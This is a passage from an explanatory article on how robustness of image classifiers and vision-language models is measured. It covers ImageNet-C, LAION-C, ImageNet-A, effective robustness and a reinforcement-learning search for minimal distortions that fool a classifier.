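| AlexNet's errors, severities 1 to 5 | 75, 85, 92, 98, 100 | 45, 50, 55, 65, 85 |
| Sum | 450 | 300 |
| ResNet-50's corruption error | 80% | 57% |
| Implied sum for ResNet-50 | 360 | 171 |
| Implied average error of ResNet-50 | 72% | 34% |

If the benchmark had only these two distortions, ResNet-50's mCE would be (80 + 57) / 2 = 68.5%. A corruption error of 57% means that the network makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 57% of the pictures wrong. Because of the division by AlexNet's error, the same improvement lowers the corruption error more on distortions that AlexNet already handled fairly well. In this example, cutting the average error by ten percentage points lowers the corruption error by 11 points for noise (10/90) and by 17 points for brightness (10/60).

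A network can also get a good mCE just by being accurate on clean pictures. The relative mCE removes this advantage by subtracting each network's clean error from its error under distortion before dividing. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, so the relative figure for noise in the example is (72 − 23.9) / (90 − 43.5), or 103%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes in noise than AlexNet, but noise raises its error slightly more, by 48.1 percentage points compared with 46.5.

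### What the first networks scored

That is roughly what Hendrycks and Dietterich found across all 15 distortions in 2019.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Clean error nearly halved from AlexNet to ResNet-50, while the relative score got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed and that mCE fell mostly because accuracy improved in general. The larger ResNeXt and DenseNet networks did improve on both scores, so the researchers expected further gains from larger networks. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary photographs and pictures repainted in artistic styles lowered its mCE to 69.3%.

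Orhan and Lake found that a defence against adversarial perturbations doesn't necessarily help on ImageNet-C. They gave ResNet-50 a memory of its training pictures and classified each new picture by its similarity to the stored ones. This raised accuracy against some small pixel perturbations, mainly when the attacker didn't know what was in the memory. It didn't improve robustness to ImageNet-C's distortions, but using features from the network trained on repainted pictures did.

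### Fog and blur in the training data

These early networks learned from ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, so noise and blur were new to them, and a good score on ImageNet-C was evidence that a network could handle unfamiliar images. Many later networks learned from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression.

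A high score on ImageNet-C may now mean that a network has learned to recognise objects under conditions absent from its training data, or that it was trained on the test conditions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also presumes that vision-language models are robust to many common distortions because their training data contains them. Earlier work found a similar overlap for tests of artistic style.

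Li and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as saturated, meaning that scores have levelled off and no longer separate good models well. The modern models they tested stayed near or above 60% accuracy on average, and lost little accuracy as the distortions became more severe. These models still make many errors, so the benchmark is saturated in a weaker sense than if they had perfect scores.

Their replacement, LAION-C, has six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. It applies each one at five intensities to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which makes 131,040 images. The table compares the accuracy of the best listed model for each distortion with that of the people tested.

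| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | shifts 4 to 20 regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
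| Geometric shapes | scatters 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars over it | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens the squares of a 14 × 14 grid | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that these distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. One is the search described above. Another is the FID, which measures how far apart two collections of images are by comparing the mean and spread of the features a network computes for each. The FID between LAION and LAION-C was about 70, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This supports their claim, but the FID compares whole collections, so it can't show that any particular distortion was absent from the training data.

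The remaining evidence is that models do worse on LAION-C, but this could also happen if the distortions destroyed the objects in the pictures. To check, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so most of these pictures still contain enough information to classify them. At the strongest mosaic setting it reached only 47.7%, and some of those pictures may be impossible to classify.

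### Models against people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and, on a smaller sample, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, 19 students each classified 600 distorted pictures in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The practice session used other distortions so that the students couldn't learn the test distortions beforehand.

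The best model overall, a large vision transformer from the EVA family, averaged 67.5%. The best person scored 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, though both date from 2024 and are several generations old. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, compared with about 6% for guessing. In studies from a few years earlier, people did far better than the best models.

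The 55.2% is the average of the best human score on each distortion, and no single person achieved it. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so "best person" means the best of about six people, each of whom saw about 300 pictures. With so few trials, a score near 55% is uncertain by five or six points either way. For mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best model and the best person are practically tied, and on the strongest vertical lines the people beat every model. The gaps of 18 to 41 points on the other three distortions are much too large to be due to chance.

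Part of the models' lead probably comes from the background. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify the object from what remains visible around it. The models' mistakes also differ from people's, so a model that beats people on LAION-C may still fail on pictures that people find easy. Agreement between models and people stayed below about 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same pictures.

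### Artificial distortions and real weather

LAION-C includes distortions that no camera, storm or transmission error would produce, such as covering a photograph with 1,200 stickers. A road operator who wants to know whether a classifier works in fog will therefore learn little from its LAION-C score. Li and colleagues accept that their distortions are highly artificial, but argue that models trained on web pictures have probably met every realistic distortion already, so any new one has to be unrealistic. They offer LAION-C as a stand-in for unexpected conditions in general.

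This seems a good reason if the question is whether models can generalise, but the road operator needn't mind that the classifier learned about fog from foggy photographs. Familiar distortions are fine for the operator's purpose, and the weaknesses of ImageNet-C are that its fog is simulated and its severities don't match any local climate.

It is also uncertain how well LAION-C measures a model's readiness for unexpected inputs. Li and colleagues infer that it measures this from the way they built it, and don't compare its scores with models' failures in real use. Its ranking of models is fairly close to that of ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks put about 83% of all pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.66).

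### Vision-language models

A model may still fail on a distortion even if its training data included similar pictures. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. They used 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families and based their main results on nine. The benchmark has 42 distortions at three severities each and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, which makes 133 settings.

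The questions came from two existing tests, 869 from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues also asked them without any picture, to find out how much the models could answer from the text alone. Seeing the picture raised accuracy by 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but only by 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. They call this difference the visual gain, and measure the damage from a distortion as a share of it:

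relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the distortion) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture)

At 100%, the distorted picture is no more useful than no picture. The strongest upsampling, a change of resolution in which software fills in pixels, reached 65.6% on MMBench.

Most mild distortions did little harm. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the low-severity settings cost at most one point on MMBench. A few distortions did a great deal of harm, and these weren't always the ones that look worst to a person:

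| Distortion | Average loss on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Darkening, high severity | 1.6 points |
| Removing all colour | 3.2 points |
| Glass blur, low severity | 8.1 points |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 points |
| Turning the picture upside down | 10.3 points |

At the single worst setting, each model's score fell by between 26 and 34 points. Strong upsampling and elastic stretching were the most damaging overall. Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect the cause is how vision transformers cut a picture into small square patches, since glass blur and stretching rearrange the contents of a patch but darkening doesn't. They didn't test this hypothesis by changing the patches.

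More severe distortions didn't always do more damage. Glass blur, for example, did the most damage at its lowest severity. Saxena and colleagues argue that such reversals can't be due to sampling because they fixed the random seeds, but a fixed seed only makes the result repeatable. A different random draw of the blur, or a different set of 532 questions, might well change the order. This uncertainty matters for small differences on MMMU-Pro, but much less for an average loss of 8.1 points across nine models.

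Saxena and colleagues also report an mCE, and for MMBench their reference model is Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet. The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, gets 62.9%. This isn't comparable to ResNeXt-101's 62.2% on ImageNet-C, because the reference model, the distortions and the task are all different.

### How unevenly one classifier fails

An average over many distortions can hide very different results for individual ones. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for each distortion for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. The model's accuracy on clean pictures is 80.9%.

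| Accuracy (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 78.8 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 65.5 |
| Snow | 66.9 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 41.9 |
| Fog | 68.0 | 62.4 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| Defocus blur | 63.5 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 |
| Contrast | 72.3 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 44.4 | 19.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.3 | 69.1 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 16.1 |
| Average of all 15 distortions | 71.0 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 48.3 | 37.4 |

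Blur hurts accuracy even at severity 1. Loss of contrast does little up to severity 3, but accuracy then falls by 43 points between severities 3 and 5. Snow is slightly easier at severity 3 than at severity 2. DeiT-S also does worse with the lightest defocus blur (63.5%) than with the strongest change in brightness (65.5%), much as the vision-language models did worse with light glass blur than with strong darkening. Severity numbers rank the settings of a single distortion and can't be compared across distortions.

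The breakdown is more useful than the average to anyone who knows what conditions a camera will work in. For example, if a camera is in severity-3 fog one day in ten and clear weather otherwise, and the simulated fog is realistic enough, DeiT-S should be right 0.9 × 80.9 + 0.1 × 53.5 = 78.2% of the time. The benchmark average of 56.0% would be far too low for this camera, though it could be far too high for one that is often badly out of focus.

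Choosing a network by its average score can mean picking one that does worse on some severe distortions. Akkaya and colleagues' own network, which processes only selected parts of the image, beats DeiT-S overall (57.8% against 56.0%) but does worse under the strongest defocus blur (20.9% against 25.9%) and the strongest loss of contrast (14.6% against 19.5%). DeiT-S has only about 22 million parameters, so its exact figures don't carry over to current large models.

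Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 vision-language models on 19 distortions at five severities. Across all comparisons of a clean picture with a distorted version, 12.0% of the answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 7.2 points even though almost 17% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. Blur most often turned right answers wrong. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean pictures and also the largest drop, 11.5 points.

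These rates are higher than an ordinary test would give, because Sui and colleagues selected their 849 questions from a pool of 4,000 partly for being sensitive to distortion. A question could qualify only if three small models changed their answers to it under distortion. Sui and colleagues therefore say their results don't estimate how often models fail in the real world. They also apply one distortion at a time, as ImageNet-C does, whereas a camera in the rain at night may produce noise, blur and compression together.

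### Noise and the models of 2026

Results for the newest models mostly concern noise. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tests ten models on questions about spatial and physical reasoning, and adds visual noise with a standard deviation of up to 40, presumably on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in the strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 56.2% |
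| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 49.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 perform almost equally well on clean pictures but nearly eight points apart on distorted ones. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports no loss for GLM-5.3 on MMMU-Pro in milder noise. With a standard deviation of 0.05, accuracy rose by 1.85 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 3.82, so the rise may be chance. MMMU-Pro is also a lenient test of visual robustness, because Saxena and colleagues' models could answer many of its questions without the picture.

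Stronger noise still does considerable damage. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tests 14 models that take text, images and sound, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with noise set to 70 on its own severity scale. On clean inputs, the six proprietary models scored 75 to 84% and the eight open ones 64 to 74%. The noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the proprietary models and 11.3 for the open ones. As with AlexNet and ResNet-50, the more accurate models lost about as much as the less accurate ones.

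## Failures on unaltered photographs

ImageNet-C and LAION-C contain altered photographs, but classifiers also fail on unaltered ones, for example because the object is partly hidden or in an unusual place. ImageNet-A is the best-known collection of such failures.

### Collecting ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding near-twins so that any confusion would be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, relying on the labels that users had given them. Then they narrowed the collection down:

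1. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. If a network got any crop right, the photograph was discarded.
2. A photograph also had to go if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. No single confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, could appear more than 15 times.
4. Graduate students picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

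For instance, they started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80 of those. About 11% of the photographs passed the filter, but this isn't ResNet-50's error rate on dragonflies, because some of those that passed may have had wrong labels or shown hardly any dragonfly.

The finished ImageNet-A set has 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet pictures of those classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The first networks tested on ImageNet-A did little better than the 0.5% expected from guessing. The table also includes two later results from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a family of vision models from Meta.

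| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on artistically repainted pictures | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained first on 14 million labelled photographs | 11.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |
| Smallest Perception Encoder | 62.4% |
| Largest Perception Encoder | 92.6% |

Training on repainted pictures clearly helped on ImageNet-C but did almost nothing here. The largest Perception Encoder, trained on 5.4 billion captioned web pictures, scores slightly above the human estimate.

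ImageNet-A is still difficult for smaller and older models. Many researchers still use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and also trained by matching web pictures to captions. Of four ImageNet variants in *PERL* (2026), an ordinary CLIP model does worst on ImageNet-A. The choice of model seems to matter more than the method built on top of it. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier on a mid-sized Perception Encoder averages 82.8% over four shifted ImageNet test sets, compared with 61.6% for the best reported CLIP method.

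### What selecting against one network does

Suppose networks X and Y each classify 80% of 10,000 photographs correctly, and 1,500 of the 2,000 photographs that X gets wrong are also ones that Y gets wrong. If we keep only the photographs that X gets wrong, X scores 0% and Y scores 25% (500 out of 2,000). If we keep only the ones that Y gets wrong, the scores swap. The two networks are equally accurate on the full set, and Y's 25% only measures how much its errors differ from X's.

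ImageNet-A is therefore biased against ResNet-50 and similar networks. But a newly trained ResNet-50 failed on nearly all the same photographs, so the errors aren't accidents of one training run. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, also had an accuracy of about 2%.

The selection also affects how quickly later models appear to improve. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 stayed close to chance. Above that point, every extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The same thing had happened with SWAG, a language test built with a similar filter. The best model scored 59% at release, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. So the rise from 2%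 to 92.6% on ImageNet-A partly reflects real progress and partly reflects how its makers chose the photographs.

### ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ACDC

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a new test set that followed ImageNet's original collection process as closely as possible and did not use a classifier to select photographs. All the classifiers did worse on it than on the original test set, but their ranking hardly changed. Years of tuning against the original test set probably don't explain the drop, because later models would then have lost the most accuracy, and they lost less than earlier ones.

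Part of the drop may come from how people selected the new photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and others that the drop is less than 3.6 points after correction for a statistical bias in the selection. Without that correction, the largest Perception Encoder still drops about five points, from 85.4% on ImageNet to 80.2% on ImageNet-V2.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how crowd workers took ObjectNet's photographs to order, with controlled backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, and the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet contain 18,574 of them. Early classifiers scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The largest Perception Encoder now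 gets 88.2% right on the shared categories. ObjectNet's licence forbids tuning a model on it and requires a red border one pixel wide around any picture posted online.

ACDC is a collection of real driving scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, with about 1,000 images for each condition. Such scenes are scarce in general driving data. A manual check in *ACDC* (2021) found only 1,346 among 10,000 annotated images from BDD100K, a large driving collection. According to *BTSeg* (2023), each ACDC image comes with a second one of the same scene in clear weather, matched by GPS. Annotators could look at the clear image to see what was in the foggy or dark one. The task in ACDC is semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on.

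### Effective robustness

More accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted photographs too. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that the model's clean score predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β predicts acc₂ from acc₁, using a line fitted to 78 standard networks trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness. The line was fitted on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy p by log(p / (1 − p)), so its predictions can never exceed 100%. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding), and r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet.

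In an invented example, a shift multiplies every standard network's odds of a right answer by 0.6. A network with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so its predicted odds after the shift are 2.4 to 1, or 70.6% accuracy. For a network with 90% clean accuracy, the odds drop from 9 to 1 down to 5.4 to 1, or 84.4% accuracy. The table applies this calculation to two hypothetical networks that Taori and colleagues use as an example.

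| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 75% | 70.6% | +4.4 points |
| Network B | 90% | 76% | 84.4% | −8.4 points |

Network B is better on both test sets, but it does much worse under the shift than expected from its clean accuracy. Effective robustness values for real networks are smaller. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a Google network trained with 300 million extra photographs, should have lost 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2 according to the line. It lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

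A training method can raise a network's effective robustness and still make it less accurate. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on video, scoring each network on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours. On one such test, the effective robustness of these networks averaged 6.7 points, but adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without adversarial training. Accuracy under the expected conditions is therefore more useful for choosing a classifier to install, while effective robustness is more useful to a researcher testing whether a training method does anything beyond improving accuracy in general.

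### Do simulated distortions predict real failures?

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions, including 38 simulated corruptions. Effective robustness to the corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24). For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Training on larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped on several real shifts, and it didn't always work. A network trained on 300 million Google photographs had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

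This comparison is hard to make on ImageNet-V2, though, because effective robustness varied little there. The largest value among accurate networks was about 2 points, and with 10,000 photographs the sampling error of a score is around 0.4 points. ImageNet-V2 also imitates ImageNet, so it presumably contains few foggy or badly blurred photographs, and a network's ability to cope with fog would have little effect on its score. Taori and colleagues did reach similar conclusions on their other real shifts, but none of those tested bad weather or blur either.

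*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) addressed this point with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) cites evidence that robustness to simulated blur strongly predicts robustness to real blur. Methods that train on altered pictures had some success with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Taori and colleagues themselves measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this set for a combination of two such methods, DeepAugment and AugMix.

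Laugros and colleagues tested whether ImageNet-C's choice of distortions was the problem. They sorted 40 simulated corruptions into six groups, putting two in the same group if training on either one helped in similar ways against the rest. Benchmarks with three corruptions from each group predicted models' losses on five real test sets with an average correlation of 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for its companion ImageNet-P. On ImageNet-V2 alone, however, both older benchmarks predicted losses better than the new ones.

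These correlations are far higher than 0.24, but Laugros and colleagues calculated them from plain drops in accuracy rather than effective robustness, across 21 models from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt. Better models tend to lose less accuracy on every test, which by itself produces a correlation between tests. Using effective robustness removes most of this effect.

A comparison with real weather has the same limitation but is more informative about individual distortions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation models on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C's 15 distortions at severity 3. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly in good weather.

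| Simulated distortion | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated distortions are a reliable stand-in for real ones. This seems reasonable for snow, even though the simulated snow doesn't look much like real snow. It is wrong for fog, because performance in simulated frost predicts performance in real fog better than performance in simulated fog does. The result for night is less surprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness distortion makes pictures lighter. A road operator choosing a model for foggy roads shouldn't rely on its score in simulated fog.

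*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared three ways of training a vision transformer and found that they ranked differently on ImageNet-C's simulated distortions than on real shifts. The ImageNet-C results for two of the three came from only one training run each, so this is weak evidence. Altogether, these results support using a simulated distortion to predict failures under its real counterpart only after someone has checked that pair. They give little reason to expect an average over many distortions to predict failures on odd viewpoints or unusual backgrounds.

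### Training CLIP without paintings and sketches

CLIP and similar models had much higher effective robustness than anything in the 2020 comparison, especially on renditions. It was unclear whether they could generalise from photographs to drawings, because their training sets contain many drawings. Earlier work had found that CLIP still did well after pictures closely resembling the test pictures were removed from its training set, but at least 11 million other renditions remained.

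Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed a whole style of picture from the data. They started from LAION-400M without near-duplicates, about 200 million pictures, and labelled 19,000 by hand. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and paintings, counted as renditions. Mixed and unclear cases formed a third group. They used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers to sort the remaining pictures, and set the threshold high enough that 98% of the pictures a classifier assigned to a style belonged to it.

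This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The high threshold excluded most of the collection. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cleaned the test sets, since some "rendition" tests contained photographs and some photograph tests contained renditions. They then trained the same CLIP model from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural test sets | Accuracy on rendition test sets |
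|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by 21.8 points, or 55%, to 17.8%. On most of the rendition sets, the model was only about 40% as accurate as one trained on a random sample of equal size. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger ones. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, since with 98% precision about a million of the pictures in LAION-Natural could be something other than natural photographs.

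On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the model trained on LAION-Natural still had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's success with drawings but none of its advantage on these photographs. The experiment doesn't show how much CLIP's handling of fog or blur depends on foggy and blurred training pictures, because such photographs count as natural and stayed in LAION-Natural. Testing this would require filtering them out too.

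### Finding the cause of a failure

Unaltered photographs can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to simulate and that tests with noise and blur would not have uncovered. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a swimming alligator that a classifier labeled as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame. They also noticed that networks often labeled hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds and snow as a shovel.

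It is much harder to say what caused these failures. The feeder photograph differs from a typical ImageNet picture in its background, but perhaps also in its lighting, framing and object size. ObjectNet has the same problem despite its controlled viewpoints. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out that many of its photographs show cluttered rooms with several objects, whereas ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up. Some of the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet may therefore come from clutter rather than rotation or viewpoint. ImageNet-R likewise mixes changes of style with large changes of shape and perspective, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) notes.

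Researchers have to alter a photograph to isolate the cause of a failure. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) did this for backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted objects from other classes into the resulting 1,137 scenes. They measured how unrelated an object and a scene were by comparing the weights that ten classifiers use for the object's class and for the class the scene came from. Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related pairs than on the most related. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's position and size.

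They also showed six of the models the scenes with no object in them. The models named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. This supports what Hendrycks and colleagues suspected about feeders and snow. But cutting and pasting probably lowers accuracy even when the background fits, so the scores for these composites don't measure how often a background causes errors in real photographs.

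Simulating fog or blur isolates its effect in the same way, because the clean and distorted pictures are otherwise identical. It also lets researchers increase the distortion step by step to see where the model begins to fail. But the simulation may be wrong, as the comparison with real fog suggests. ACDC's pairs come closest to combining the two approaches, since both images show the same place. The match is only approximate, though, and the traffic and light will have changed between the two drives, so some of a model's extra errors in the foggy image may not be due to the fog.

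## Reinforcement learning that finds the smallest distortion

A tester can gradually strengthen simulated noise until a classifier fails. RLAB, the reinforcement-learning agent that Sarkar and colleagues built at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, does this patch by patch and tries to make the classifier fail with as little change to the photograph as possible. The L2 distance at which the label changes serves as a robustness score, and a larger distance means a more robust classifier.

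The score is only an upper limit on the true smallest distance, because a better search might find a smaller change. RLAB's average of 2.48 is about a hundred times the distance at which Ford and colleagues' gradient search fooled a network on one ImageNet photograph, but RLAB is limited to ordinary noise on small patches and has no access to the network's gradients.

### One photograph, patch by patch

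Sarkar and colleagues cut a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The search then goes through these steps:

1. It tries a weak dose of the distortion on each patch and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. For patches that already carry distortion, it records how far that probability would recover if the patch returned to its original state.
2. It ranks the patches in two lists. The list for adding starts with the patches where a dose does the most damage for its L2 distance. The list for removing starts with the patches whose restoration would help the classifier least.
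3. The agent chooses how many patches to distort from the top of the first list, between one and eight, and how many to restore from the top of the second. It always restores fewer than it distorts.
4. The search makes these changes and puts the new picture through the victim model. If the label is still correct, it goes back to the first step, up to 3,500 times.
5. Once the label is wrong, a clean-up removes distortion that the failure doesn't need.

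*Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version, which used barely visible noise to make a classifier label a panda "dolphin". Its clean-up step repeatedly restores the patch that most reduces the L2 distance from the original image for the smallest shift in the class probabilities, and stops before the label becomes correct again.

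The agent does not choose which patches come first. It receives the two lists, the class probabilities and the L2 distance over the last four steps, and it outputs how many patches to distort and how many to restore. If it may also restore no patches, there are 36 possible pairs. In Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues' *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent picked only one number, N. The search then distorted N + 1 patches and restored N, so each step added distortion to one more patch overall.

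Sarkar and colleagues trained a dueling deep Q-network to make this choice. An ordinary deep Q-network estimates a separate Q-value for each action. A dueling network splits the estimate into V(s), the value of being in state s at all, and A(s, a), the advantage of action a over the others, and then adds them up:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′)

When an image is one step from making the classifier fail, nearly every action is good, and it hardly matters whether the agent distorts four patches or five. The dueling network can learn this as a single high V(s) from any action it tries, whereas an ordinary network has to learn it separately for each action.

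Each dose of noise has a variance of 0.005, so it typically changes a value by about 0.07. A 2 by 2 patch has 12 values, so one dose produces an L2 distance of about 0.07 × √12 = 0.245. Squared distances add up across patches, so a hundred doses on different patches produce a distance of about 0.245 × √100 = 2.45. RLAB's average of 2.48 therefore corresponds to noise on roughly a hundred patches, less than 1% of the picture.

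### Noise, brightness, blur or dead pixels

Users can choose the distortion filter or write their own. The agent then learns a policy for that filter, while the strength of a single dose stays fixed. Sarkar and colleagues report four filters, each used alone against ResNet-50:

| Filter | One dose | Average queries | Mean L2 | Largest L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | variance 0.005 | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
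| Brightness | 0.1 darker | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation of 1 | 201 | 5.33 | 9.30 |
| Dead pixels | half the pixels in the patch | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

The search succeeded on every photograph with every filter. The query counts depend heavily on how much distortion the search adds at a time, so comparing the rows doesn't show whether a camera's loose lens or failing sensor is the bigger danger. When Sarkar and colleagues darkened patches by 0.5 at a time instead of 0.1, the average fell from 266 queries to 82. With noise of variance 0.0005, it rose to 981.

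Rows are also hard to compare by L2. Dead pixels have the largest distance because a pixel that goes black changes a lot, but that distance is a poor guide to how often sensors lose pixels. The table is more useful for comparing two classifiers under the same filter and dose.

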